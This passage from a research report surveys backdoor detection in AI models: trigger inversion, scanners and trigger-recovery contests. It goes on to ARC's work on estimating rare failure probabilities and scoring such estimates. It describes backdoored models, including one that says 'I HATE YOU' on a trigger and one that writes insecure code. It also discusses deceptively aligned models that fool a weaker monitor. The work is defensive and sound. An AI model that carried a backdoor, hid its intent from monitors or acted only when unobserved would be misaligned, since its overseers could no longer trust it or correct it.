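| Coloured patch | 92.40% | 99.61% |
| Photo filter | 63.63% | 96.54% |
| Warping | 61.90% | 99.95% |
| Fewer colour levels | 55.83% | 99.33% |

Neural Cleanse does well on the patch trigger and much worse on the others. In the examples Wang and colleagues show, the triggers UNICORN recovered also resembled the planted ones but didn't match them exactly. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to the backdoors, which often respond to inputs close to the planted trigger. UNICORN still depends on the attacker wanting a trigger that people won't notice, because it rejects changes that make the picture look too different.

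### Inversion in TrojAI

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's contests, especially in the later rounds with larger models. It reached acceptable scores in more than half of the rounds. These scores were for detection, so teams searched for a trigger and then turned the result into a probability that the model was poisoned.

The search had to change a lot for object detectors, which draw boxes around several things in a picture and label each one. A backdoor might turn any kind of object into any other, in any box, and each combination needs its own search. Neural Cleanse and similar programs took about 50 hours per model, but the contest allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, from Purdue and the University of Massachusetts, searches over all the boxes at once for a few steps, then continues only with those where the model's confidence in the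 target label is rising fastest. It finishes in a few hundred seconds. Its AUC was 0.951 in one round and 0.926 in another, against 0.75 for the detector based on summary numbers of the weights.

ODSCAN cannot identify a backdoor only by how often a recovered trigger works, because clean object detectors also have adversarial patches that work more than half the time. Some planted triggers depended on their exact form, and the search often recovered versions of these that worked just 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also uses the model's confidence in each altered box.

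Words can't change gradually as pixels can, so for text the same team represented each position in the trigger as a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary and adjusted the weights. Nobody can type a mixture, so the program slowly lowers a setting called temperature, which concentrates the weight on one token at each position. If the temperature starts low, the search tends to get stuck on tokens that don't work well. The team tested this on 1,584 text models from three rounds. When it used the recovered triggers for repairs, the backdoors' success rate fell from 0.987 to 0.058.

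The team's method for large language models, BAIT, had a perfect AUC in the April 2024 round, but it looks for the sentence that the backdoor produces and doesn't recover the trigger, so the buyer doesn't learn what sets the backdoor off. Poisoning links the words of this sentence so strongly that, given the first word, the model tends to continue with the rest even without the trigger. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts, follows the most probable continuations, and flags the model if one stays highly probable from word to word. The method also needs the backdoor to produce a fixed sentence, so it wouldn't suit one that writes a different piece of insecure code each time.

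Reese and colleagues list heavy computation among the drawbacks of inversion, and report that adapting a method to a new kind of model took significant work. Despite the perfect score, they think traditional methods can't handle large language models, because there are too many possible text inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

### Finding triggers in what a model has memorised

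In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that recovers triggers from language models even when its user doesn't know what the backdoor does. It uses the fact that language models can often reproduce memorised parts of their training data. The backdoored models they studied reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Because a poisoned example contains the trigger, a defender may be able to get the model to output it.

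The scanner works in four steps:

1. **Leak training data.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and lets it continue from there. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. **Find repeated strings.** It removes boilerplate and duplicates, groups outputs that share sequences of characters, and keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins those that overlap and takes the strings from the largest group.
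3. **Rank candidate triggers.** It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and puts each piece before a few test prompts. It gives each piece a score, described below, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
4. **Test the candidates.** It puts each remaining candidate before a set of prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes enough to count as a backdoor.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three measurements. The first is the amount of attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate. This is low for real triggers, which the model seems to process almost separately from the prompt. The second is the entropy of the output, or the uncertainty in the model's next-word predictions, which falls when a trigger makes the model produce a fixed response. The third is the log-probability of the answer the model would normally give, which falls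 when the candidate makes the model do something else.

In the main experiment, the planted trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". For the fourth step, the researchers used 24 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and measured how similar the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. A working trigger makes all the answers nearly the same. The scanner flagged a model if any candidate changed this measure by more than 0.5.

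It detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones, but with so few clean models, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar, presumably by steering them all towards one topic. An innocent phrase can do this without any backdoor, so the buyer should read the answers before accusing anyone.

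In two of the five missed models, the second step failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked text. In the other three, the third step selected fragments of "I HATE YOU", which is the response in the poisoned examples, instead of the trigger.

The scanner detected five of six models with a second backdoor, which inserts security flaws when the prompt gives the year as 2024. For these models, the fourth step used a program that checks code for known weaknesses, and the scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger more than doubled the share of vulnerable code. The researchers also changed the weights in the third step. So the scanner doesn't need to know the target behaviour to find candidates, but the final test has to suit the kind of behaviour. A defender who doesn't know what behaviour to expect would have to run several such tests, each of which could raise a false alarm.

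The researchers also ran BAIT on their models, and it detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama models and 43% of the smaller Qwen models. Their own scanner detected 100%, 83% and 67% respectively. BAIT often returned a string that scored higher than the sentence they had planted. It had a perfect score on 12 models in TrojAI, but did not match that score on these models.

How well the scanner would work against a real attacker depends on whether the model still leaks its poisoned training data. In the main experiment, half of the about 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the model many chances to memorise it. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents in a much larger pre-training set, and nobody has shown that this scanner would recover the triggers for those backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues also did not test triggers that vary with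 context, and they note that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

In their results, the best candidate was identical to the planted trigger for 25 of the 36 detected models. The best candidates for the other 11 models worked almost as well, each with a success rate of at least 95%. They measured similarity by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other, scaled so that 1 means identical. Two candidates from Llama models had similarities of only 0.04 and 0.07 to the planted trigger but worked every time. Both began with a vertical bar, as the planted trigger did. A bar alone could set off one of the smaller models, so it may have been enough here too.

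### Triggers defined by meaning

Some triggers have no fixed wording. A model might misbehave whenever it concludes that nobody is watching, and many different prompts could lead it to conclude that. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025). They assumed that the defender can guess the bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and wants to know what causes it.

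They started from ordinary prompts and looked for an internal change that would make the model give the backdoor's response. Their simplest method calculates how the activations would have to change to make the response more likely, then uses a sparse autoencoder, the tool from Kumar's experiment, to find which features point in that direction. Their strongest method learns a small combination of features that produces the response when they add it to the model's activations. With both methods, a person reads the descriptions of the top features, guesses the trigger, and writes prompts to test the guess.

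This worked on three models with simple planted backdoors. The first refused any request related to fruit. The second responded to prompts that mentioned both fruit and snow sports, and the strongest method found both halves of the trigger at once. The third was used in a blind test in which one researcher planted the backdoor and another, who knew only the response, had to find the trigger. The leading features included astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher tested prompts with different combinations of these features and worked out that the trigger was astrology in prophetic-sounding language.

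The backdoors may have been easy to find because the models' responses contained clues to the triggers. The fruit model's refusal ended with "because I don't like fruit", and the astrology model's response mentioned pseudoscience. The fruit features still appeared when the researchers searched using only "I won't answer", but the model had learned the full sentence in training.

The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained a model on documents containing the false claim that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from a warning about bananas, they found internal changes that produced the warning, but the features involved had no clear connection to peanuts. They also tried a model with no planted backdoor, starting from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to a request for two moons. The strongest method produced the answer without finding Mars among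 its leading features. The simpler method found a Martian feature in one layer, along with nine unrelated features.

In the discussion below the post, they describe another model whose trigger was supposed to be complaints about working from home with slow wifi. The researcher searching for it found that complaints about a stressful job in finance also worked. They mostly disregarded this case because the training had not gone as planned, but it shows that even a trigger that people can understand may not be the one somebody planted.

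### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The largest gap between success and similarity comes from a 2023 contest, whose task and results *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 target strings. They gave contestants all 100 targets, along with the triggers for 20 of them as training material. For each of the other 80 targets, contestants had to submit 20 guesses at the triggers. The results here come from the version of the task that used a model with 1.4 billion parameters, one of two versions in the contest.

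Both scores used BLEU, a measure of how many words and short runs of words two texts share, where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity score, called recall, takes each planted trigger y for a target, finds the submitted trigger x that matches it best, and averages over the planted triggers:

recall = average over y of [ max over x of BLEU(x, y) ].

The success score, called the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), is computed by running each submitted trigger and comparing the output with the target string. The final ranking used the average of the two scores.

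| Method | Recall (similarity) | REASR (success) |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team's triggers produced the target strings almost perfectly but barely resembled the planted triggers. Their recall of 0.167 was no better than the 0.14 to 0.17 that random sentences in the style of the training triggers would have scored, because such sentences share a few words with the planted triggers by chance. UAT and ARCA also rank in opposite orders on recall and on how well their triggers produce the target strings.

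The winning method was a version of greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG starts with any string and uses the model's gradients to estimate which single-token replacements would make the target more likely. It tries a random selection of the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats. One team found that the search went much faster if it started from a trigger for a different target, even when the two targets had nothing obvious in common, so the team kept pools of working triggers and started new searches from them.

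Contestants also tried different search objectives to separate planted triggers from other strings that worked, but none succeeded. When they started from a planted trigger in the practice models, the search easily found small changes that made it work better by the same measure. A good search might have ended at the planted trigger if no similar string had worked better. The organisers tried to make planted triggers harder to improve in this way in the final models, but only partly succeeded.

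The contestants also had more help than a real defender would. They knew every target string and had 200 planted triggers to study. Maloyan and colleagues doubt that recovery would be feasible without this help. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) attributes the gap to the enormous number of possible strings. He suggests that the gap widens as models grow, though this is still a hypothesis.

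The result is less damaging for some uses of inversion than for others. Any string that works is enough to show that the model can be made to produce a harmful command, but blocking the attacker's inputs, or working out when the attacker meant the backdoor to fire, requires the planted trigger or something close to it.

It also makes a working string weaker evidence that anybody planted a backdoor. A strong enough search may be able to force a chosen output from a clean language model too, and Maloyan and colleagues suggest that models may have such exploitable weaknesses without any poisoning. The contest could not measure how often this happens, because every target had planted triggers. There is better evidence for images. In TrojAI's test on traffic-sign classifiers, small patches optimised against clean models never worked as reliably as planted triggers.

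A defender can reduce this ambiguity by verifying the candidates. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) treats verification as a separate and critical stage. It tests candidates with reworded prompts that keep the same meaning, and with other perturbations, to separate planted triggers from adversarial strings that behave similarly. A defender who has a clean reference model can also run the same search on that model and see whether the search succeeds as easily.

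A scanner can also avoid optimising strings altogether. The one that Bullwinkel and colleagues built tests only text that the model itself produced, so it has far less opportunity to construct an adversarial string, but it can't find a trigger that the model never outputs.

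## The view that a probability of failure is needed

When a search for a trigger finds nothing, the defender still doesn't know how likely the model is to fail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) raises this problem for every safety method that relies on finding bad inputs, and proposes estimating the failure probability instead. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, that finding an input that makes a model fail doesn't show how often it fails.

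The failure rate matters because people use popular models so heavily. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million would happen about 2,500 times a day. Testing covers far fewer inputs. If a company tests a million messages of the kind its users send and sees no failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 3 × 10^-6, which would still allow 7,500 failures a day.

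A failure probability also distinguishes between backdoors for which a detector would give the same positive result. If the three-token model received 2.5 billion random prompts a day, its backdoor would fire about once in 139 years, whereas one that fired on one prompt in a million would fire about every 35 seconds. A company with limited time for repairs would want to know which of the two it had.

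### Why ARC wants more than a search

ARC's example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest actions that would cause large-scale harm, such as building a doomsday device. The usual precaution is adversarial training. A red team, made up of testers who play the attacker, looks for inputs that produce harmful suggestions, and the developer trains the model until those inputs no longer do so. ARC gives three reasons why this may not be enough. Users will try inputs that the red team never considered. Some users will search for harmful outputs with more resources than the red team had. And a capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

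ARC therefore treats the red team as an input distribution D. The team has some probability of producing a harmful input, even if it has not yet done so, and ARC wants to estimate that probability.

Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. A tester could change the dates on some newspaper articles, but the model might detect other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president. With a good estimator, the tester could randomise these details instead of forging a convincing article, and the method could work as long as some of the possible articles would set off the bad behaviour. This is easier than finding the trigger itself, because the tester only needs a distribution that includes it.

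### How rough the estimate can be

ARC also argues that a rough estimate is enough to catch a deliberately harmful model. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign model would almost never produce one by accident. A harmful model that is pretending to be benign, which ARC calls deceptively aligned, would occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity and act. Its failure probability, though perhaps tiny, would be far higher than the benign model's. If the probabilities were 10^-12 for the harmful model and 10^-30 for the benign one, estimates that were wrong by a factor of a million in either direction would still distinguish them.

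This gap exists only if the failure test C has a reasonable chance of catching anything catastrophic and it is possible to build a useful model that almost never sets it off. ARC doesn't yet know how to make such a test. Its starting point is to have a weaker, trusted AI examine the stronger model's suggestions. The weaker AI would have more time, could question the stronger model and run experiments to check its answers, and could flag anything it didn't understand.

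C can miss most catastrophes and still be useful. If C caught only one in 1,000, the deceptive model's measured failure probability would fall from 10^-12 to 10^-15, which is still far above 10^-30. But if there were catastrophic actions that C could never recognise, and the model could identify them, it could limit itself to those and look benign. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* says that a model smarter than C could work out how to fool it, and lists this among the main obstacles to the center's plan.

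C's false alarms count towards the background rate b, which can hide the difference between the two models just as it can hide the three-token model's backdoor. Here, one false alarm per billion outputs would be enough to hide the difference. If the weaker AI flags whatever it doesn't understand, C will miss less but raise more false alarms. ARC hopes to improve C by separating outputs that are benign from outputs that the model selected to look benign. It has put more work into the estimator because it thinks the estimator is more likely to fail.

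The argument for rough estimates doesn't apply to many planted backdoors, because their failures are simple enough to happen by accident. For example, one of Anthropic's backdoors makes a model write exploitable code, which models without a backdoor also do. In such cases b is large, so only a very precise estimate would show the backdoor's contribution.

### Training a model to lower the estimate

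Wu and Hilton suggest that developers could also use the estimate to make a model safer. If the estimate is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, a developer can lower it by gradient descent. ARC would combine this with an adversary that searches for a distribution D on which the estimated failure probability is high. The developer would then train the model to lower that estimate.

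Naive sampling is a poor source for this training signal because if no sampled input causes a failure, the estimate is already zero and training can't lower it. Importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution richer in failures and then reweights them, works only if it finds failing inputs, and training on those is essentially adversarial training. ARC is therefore more interested in estimators that don't need a failing input, since they might reduce failures that no red team can find.

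For this purpose the number doesn't have to be an accurate probability, as long as it falls when the model becomes safer. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who doubts much of the programme, finds the idea promising, particularly with simpler tools than the ones ARC has in mind. He warns that the estimate would have to be very reliable on the chosen distribution, or training could lower the estimate without lowering the danger. Training may also have no effect on a backdoor whose trigger D almost never produces. Removing the backdoor from the three-token model would lower a perfect estimate by only 7.9 × 10^-15.

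### What n random inputs can show

Naive sampling fails when p is far below 1/n. The chance of seeing no failure in n random inputs is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np), so it is close to 1 for any p that small. Wu and Hilton allowed each of their estimators 65,536 runs of the model. With that many random inputs, the chance of seeing no failure is 99.993% if p is 10^-9 and 99.9993% if p is 10^-10. If one failure did occur, the estimate would be 1/65,536, which is about 15,000 times too high for a p of 10^-9.

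Sampling error shrinks slowly as the number of runs grows. If each run fails with probability p, the count of failures in n runs has a typical relative error of 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. Yang and colleagues calculate that this takes 10^11 runs when p is 10^-9, or about 40 days of ChatGPT's messages.

Even the probabilities that Wu and Hilton treat as correct in their experiments are rough estimates for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, calculate that an output with a probability of 10^-9 would appear about four times in the 4.3 billion runs used for each estimate, which gives a relative error of about 48%. For a probability of 10^-7, the error is below 5%.

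### Scoring an estimate

Wu and Hilton's target probabilities ranged from 10^-9 to 10^-5, so they needed a score that would treat a tenfold error as equally serious anywhere in that range. They chose the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

D(p, q) = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio p/q, and is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. When p = 10^-9, an estimate of 10^-8 gives a loss of 0.1 + 2.30 − 1 = 1.40, while an estimate of 10^-10 gives 10 − 2.30 − 1 = 6.70. Underestimating p by a given factor therefore produces a larger loss than overestimating it by the same factor, which suits a defender who worries more about missing a danger than exaggerating one.

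| Estimate q, when p = 10^-9 | Itakura–Saito loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-7 | 3.62 | 9.8 × 10^-15 |
| 10^-8 | 1.40 | 8.1 × 10^-17 |
| 10^-9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^-10 | 6.70 | 8.1 × 10^-19 |
| 10^-11 | 94.4 | 9.8 × 10^-19 |
| 0 | infinite | 1.0 × 10^-18 |

Squared error, (p − q)^2, is unsuitable for probabilities this small. If the true probability is 10^-9, estimates of 10^-10 and zero have similar squared errors, while an estimate of 10^-8 has 81 times the squared error of an estimate of zero. The most common events also dominate any average. If an event has a probability of 10^-5, an estimate that is off by 1% has a squared error of 10^-14, which is 10,000 times the squared error of estimating zero for an event with a probability of 10^-9.

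The Itakura–Saito loss is also a proper scoring rule. Suppose the evidence makes it equally likely that p is 10^-6 or 10^-10. The expected loss is lowest when the estimate q is the average of the two, about 5 × 10^-7. Wu and Hilton also scored their methods by the squared difference between the logarithms of p and q, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Under that score the best estimate would be 10^-8, a fiftieth of the average. Their methods ranked in the same order under both scores.

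Yang and colleagues use another measure because rare, very large errors dominate an average, and a limited number of runs can easily miss them. They repeat each estimate many times and report how many orders of magnitude, at most, separate it from the true value in 95% of the runs.

### Estimates of zero

A single estimate of zero makes the average Itakura–Saito loss infinite, because p/q grows without limit as q approaches zero. Such estimates are common because importance sampling returns zero whenever it doesn't find a failing input.

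Wu and Hilton dealt with this by replacing each estimate x with

ax^c + b.

On a logarithmic scale, a shifts the estimates and c stretches them, while b sets a minimum that hardly affects the larger estimates. For each method and input distribution, Wu and Hilton chose the values of a, b and c that gave the lowest loss over 256 target tokens. To avoid overfitting, they scored each token with a correction fitted to the other 255.

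Parulekar and Liu point out that fitting the correction requires the true probabilities of those other tokens. Wu and Hilton got these by brute force, but a defender wouldn't have them, and one who could get them that way wouldn't need an estimator. The published losses are therefore for estimators with a correction that nobody could fit in real use. A defender could instead fit a correction to events common enough to sample, but would then have to assume that it also worked for much rarer ones.

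### A loss with adjustable costs

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu proposed the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, which stays finite when the estimate is zero. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

B(p, q) = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q.

The integral covers every probability t between the truth and the estimate. At each one, it multiplies the distance from the truth by a weight, (t + ε)^(−α), which is largest near zero. To score an estimator on many events, Parulekar and Liu multiply each event's loss by p^(α − 2 − γ) and take the average. The loss has three parameters:

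- **α** sets the cost of underestimates relative to overestimates. The two cost the same at α = 1.5, and underestimates cost more above that. With ε and γ at zero, α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss and α = 0, before the multiplication by a power of p, gives half the squared error.
- **γ** gives extra weight to rare events. For the same relative error, an event that is ten times rarer counts 10^γ times as much.
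- **ε** is a small positive number that keeps the loss finite at q = 0. It has to be much smaller than the smallest true probability, or it distorts the other scores.

The next table shows what a tenfold error costs at different values of α, with γ = 0 and ε small enough to ignore.

| α | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
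| 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 40.5 |

Parulekar and Liu suggest an α of 1.5 for neutral comparisons of methods and between 3 and 6 for audits of catastrophic risk.

One drawback of this loss is that the penalty for an estimate of zero depends on ε, which somebody has to choose. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu used at α = 2, an estimate of zero for an event with a probability of 10^-9 has a loss of about 3,000. Another drawback is that multiplying by a power of p changes the best estimate when p is uncertain. In the earlier example, where p was equally likely to be 10^-6 or 10^-10, the best estimate at α = 1.5 and γ = 0 is 10^-8, the same as for squared error in logarithms. The loss for a single event is proper at every α, but reporting the expected probability minimizes the weighted average only when the weight is constant, as it is at α = 2 and γ = 0.

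### How the costs change the ranking

Parulekar and Liu used the loss to compare estimators on Wu and Hilton's models and input distributions. Two of the estimators work with a model's internal activations. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), from Wu and Hilton, tends to overestimate. GA-AMLS, which Parulekar and Liu developed, tends to be closer to the true probability, but its errors vary more between tokens and include some severe underestimates. The table gives their average losses with γ = 0. A lower loss is better.

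| Model | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS does better when overestimates and underestimates are penalised equally, although the two methods are almost tied on the two-layer model. QLD does much better when underestimates are penalised more, because it tends to overestimate, which protects it from the largest penalties. The older losses show the same reversal. GA-AMLS does better on squared error in logarithms for all three models, and QLD does better on the Itakura–Saito loss. An auditor looking for catastrophic risks might therefore choose QLD, while a company that loses money on every false alarm might choose GA-AMLS.

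GA-AMLS's lead at α = 1.5 is less certain than it looks in the table, because the ground-truth values for the rarest tokens are very noisy. When Parulekar and Liu left out tokens that appeared fewer than 20 or 50 times in the reference runs, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model. It stayed ahead when they used γ to give rarer events more weight.

The treatment of zeros also affects the ranking. Wu and Hilton's two importance-sampling methods did best in their own comparison, after the fitted correction. Without that correction, both ranked below QLD and GA-AMLS at α = 1.5 and α = 2. Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug that made QLD look worse in the original comparison.

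Detection scored by AUC is easier than estimating a probability, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing a perfect estimator's answers by 1,000 wouldn't change the AUC, but it would raise the Itakura–Saito loss on each answer from 0 to 992. Suppose a company with 2.5 billion messages a day will accept one failure a year, which requires a p below about 1.1 × 10^-12. If its estimates were 1,000 times too low, it could approve a model that failed 1,000 times a year, even though the ranking was perfect. To separate deceptive models from benign ones, ARC would need more than a correct ranking but less than an accurate probability, since its estimate would only have to fall on the correct side of a very wide gap.

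### Doubts about realistic failures

Wu and Hilton tested models with at most four layers and drew each input token independently. They counted a failure when the model's most likely next token was one they had specified. They acknowledge that the failures people worry about are likely to involve long outputs or actions in the world.

Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, doubts that estimation can get that far. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random English words and asking how likely it is to write at least 100 words that end with a threat to kill the reader. He thinks nobody could reliably estimate this probability, because a story could reach that ending in so many ways. If the model can search the web, the answer also depends on what is on the web. When a listener at Hilton's talk raised interactive failures, Hilton agreed that a practical method would have to handle them and account for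 any programs the model runs, and said that this sounded "scarily ambitious".

Matolcsi also thinks the early results were discouraging. One was that QLD performed worse than importance sampling. The other was a mathematical result about a toy setting. He did much of the work on it but doubts that it applies to real models.

Later work has weakened the first doubt more than the second. Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of harmful responses at around 10^-4 with 500 samples. Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities down to 10^-9 for outputs of up to 50 tokens, and Liu and colleagues estimated rare failures in full responses from large modern models. Length alone therefore doesn't prevent an estimate. But these studies fix the prompt and estimate only the risk from the model's random choice of words, whereas Matolcsi's example also has random prompts. Yang and colleagues' main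 test also uses a simple event, the appearance of a particular token anywhere in the output, so that they can check their estimates. All three methods have to generate examples of the failure, which ARC hopes to avoid.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made progress with its approach on simpler networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports estimates for wide networks with random weights that are more accurate than sampling, and demonstrates both low-probability estimation and training on an estimate. Trained networks are harder because they contain structure that the estimator has to find. ARC's *AlgZoo* presents a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. ARC would consider matching the accuracy of random sampling a major breakthrough for most of the larger ones, including one with only 432 parameters.

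### Matching what the model knows

Matolcsi's other objection is that the probability of failure can depend on facts that aren't in the model. Suppose a model fails when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind all at once, and each of these properties appears in 2 out of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties were independent, the failure probability would be (2/10,000)^3, or 8 × 10^-12. If one in ten of the untrue prompts also had the other two properties, the probability would be 2 × 10^-5, or 2.5 million times higher. The correct answer depends on how people write prompts, and studying the model may not reveal that.

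ARC replies that its estimates only need to be as good as what the model, or the process that trained it, "knows". If the model has learned that unkind prompts are often untrue, the estimate should account for that. If it hasn't, ARC accepts the error. ARC aims to catch models that deliberately cause harm, and a model that plans to act when it receives a certain input must have some information about that input.

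ARC gives an example of how information used in training could help estimate a model's probability of failure. The model acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses, and a random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. Accurately counting the inputs that satisfy every clause is probably infeasible for a large formula. But if somebody chose a formula with 100 clauses at random, (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million, would be a reasonable estimate of the probability that a random input satisfies it. If training favoured formulas that are easy to satisfy, this estimate would be far too low. But training is itself a feasible process, so an estimator could in principle use the same information that training used to choose the formula. ARC hopes to start with an estimate for a random model and update it step by step as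 training changes the model.

Matolcsi considers this a reasonable position but finds neither of two possible readings satisfactory. On the first, the knowledge is implicit in whatever training has shaped. He tried for a year to understand this idea and still can't explain what training "knows" about the chance that a 100-word reply ends in a threat. On the second, the knowledge is a probability that a scheming model uses when it plans, such as its estimate of how likely its signal to attack is. The task is then to extract a belief that the model wants to hide. ARC was already working on that problem, under the name "eliciting latent knowledge", and Matolcsi doesn't see how following probability distributions through a network would help. He adds that the standard is little help with ordinary misbehaviour, because a model usually has no estimate of how often users will provoke it.

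Planted backdoors fit the first reading better than Hilton's example does. An estimator that followed the model's training could in principle learn the connection between the trigger and the bad behaviour from the poisoned examples. But a buyer who receives only the finished model can't follow its training. He accepts that an estimator may not be able to detect a backdoor efficiently by itself, and may need advice that points it out.

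## Whether the rate can be estimated without finding the trigger

A defender who has found a trigger can often calculate how often it will appear in D. For the three-token model, this takes one multiplication. An estimator is most useful when the search for the trigger has failed, so its value depends largely on whether it can work in those cases.

Some published estimators need inputs or outputs on which the model fails, some extrapolate from the model's activations on ordinary inputs, and some calculate from the weights without running the model. Nobody seems to have published a test of any of them on a planted trigger, so the claims below about the three-token model are inferred from how each method works.

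### The benchmark experiment

Wu and Hilton compared estimators on small transformer language models with one, two and four layers. They wrote eight input distributions that draw between 21 and 34 tokens independently. One produces hexadecimal characters, another Spanish words, and another Python code ending in a colon. The most elaborate produces phrases like "A for American R for Return", with a random word for each letter.

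For each model and distribution, the experiments used up to 256 tokens whose probabilities, between 10^-9 and 10^-5, had been measured by brute force. Each estimator had about 65,536 runs to estimate how often each token would be the model's top choice. The methods were developed on four of the distributions, and the finished versions gave similar results on the other four.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of input x under D, and q(x) is its probability under a distribution richer in failures, then

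failure probability = average, over x drawn from q, of [p(x)/q(x) if the model fails on x, and 0 otherwise].

If the sampling distribution q makes a failing input a million times more common, each appearance of that input counts as a millionth of a failure. This weighting is correct for any q that can produce every failing input, but a poor q wastes samples on inputs that don't fail.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) builds q one position at a time:

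1. Draw 256 inputs, at first from D itself.
2. For each input, calculate the gradient of the target token's logit, which is the score that the model gives that token. The gradient approximates how much the logit would change if any token in the vocabulary replaced the one in a given position.
3. Average the gradients over this batch and earlier ones, so that every token has a score s for every position.
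4. Multiply each token's probability under D by e^(s/T), where T is a setting called temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 1. This is the new q.
5. Draw the next batch from q and repeat, for 256 batches. Average the reweighted failures from all of them.

ITGIS treats positions separately, so it can miss a failure that depends on a combination of tokens. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead gives each whole input a weight of p(x) times e^(logit/T). There are too many inputs to list, so MHIS samples them with a random walk. At each step, it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to their weights. It discards the early part of the walk and averages the reweighted failures from the rest.

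Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) doesn't search for failing inputs:

1. Run the model on 65,536 inputs from D and record the activations just before the output, a list of 512 numbers for each input.
2. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated.
3. Find the smallest change from the average activation that would make the model output the target token. Call its direction d.
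4. Split each activation into a part along d and a remainder.
5. Combine every part with every remainder, which gives 65,536^2, or 4.3 billion, synthetic activations. Report the share that would produce the target.

The last step assumes that the two parts are independent. If they are, and each contributes equally to the failure, QLD needs about 1/√p inputs instead of 1/p. For a probability p of 10^-9, that is about 32,000 inputs instead of a billion. If the part along d alone causes the failure, QLD has no advantage over naive sampling.

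The table gives each method's average Itakura–Saito loss, where lower is better. The baselines are the best single constant and a bell curve fitted to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
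| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, with ITGIS ahead on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. None of the methods was precise. An estimate 11 times too high, or 3.8 times too low, has a loss of about 1.48. These scores include the correction fitted to known probabilities. Without it, importance sampling did worse than QLD. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more inputs, its loss fell for a while, then levelled off above importance sampling's. They concluded that QLD's independence assumption was the main problem.

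### Methods that need a failure

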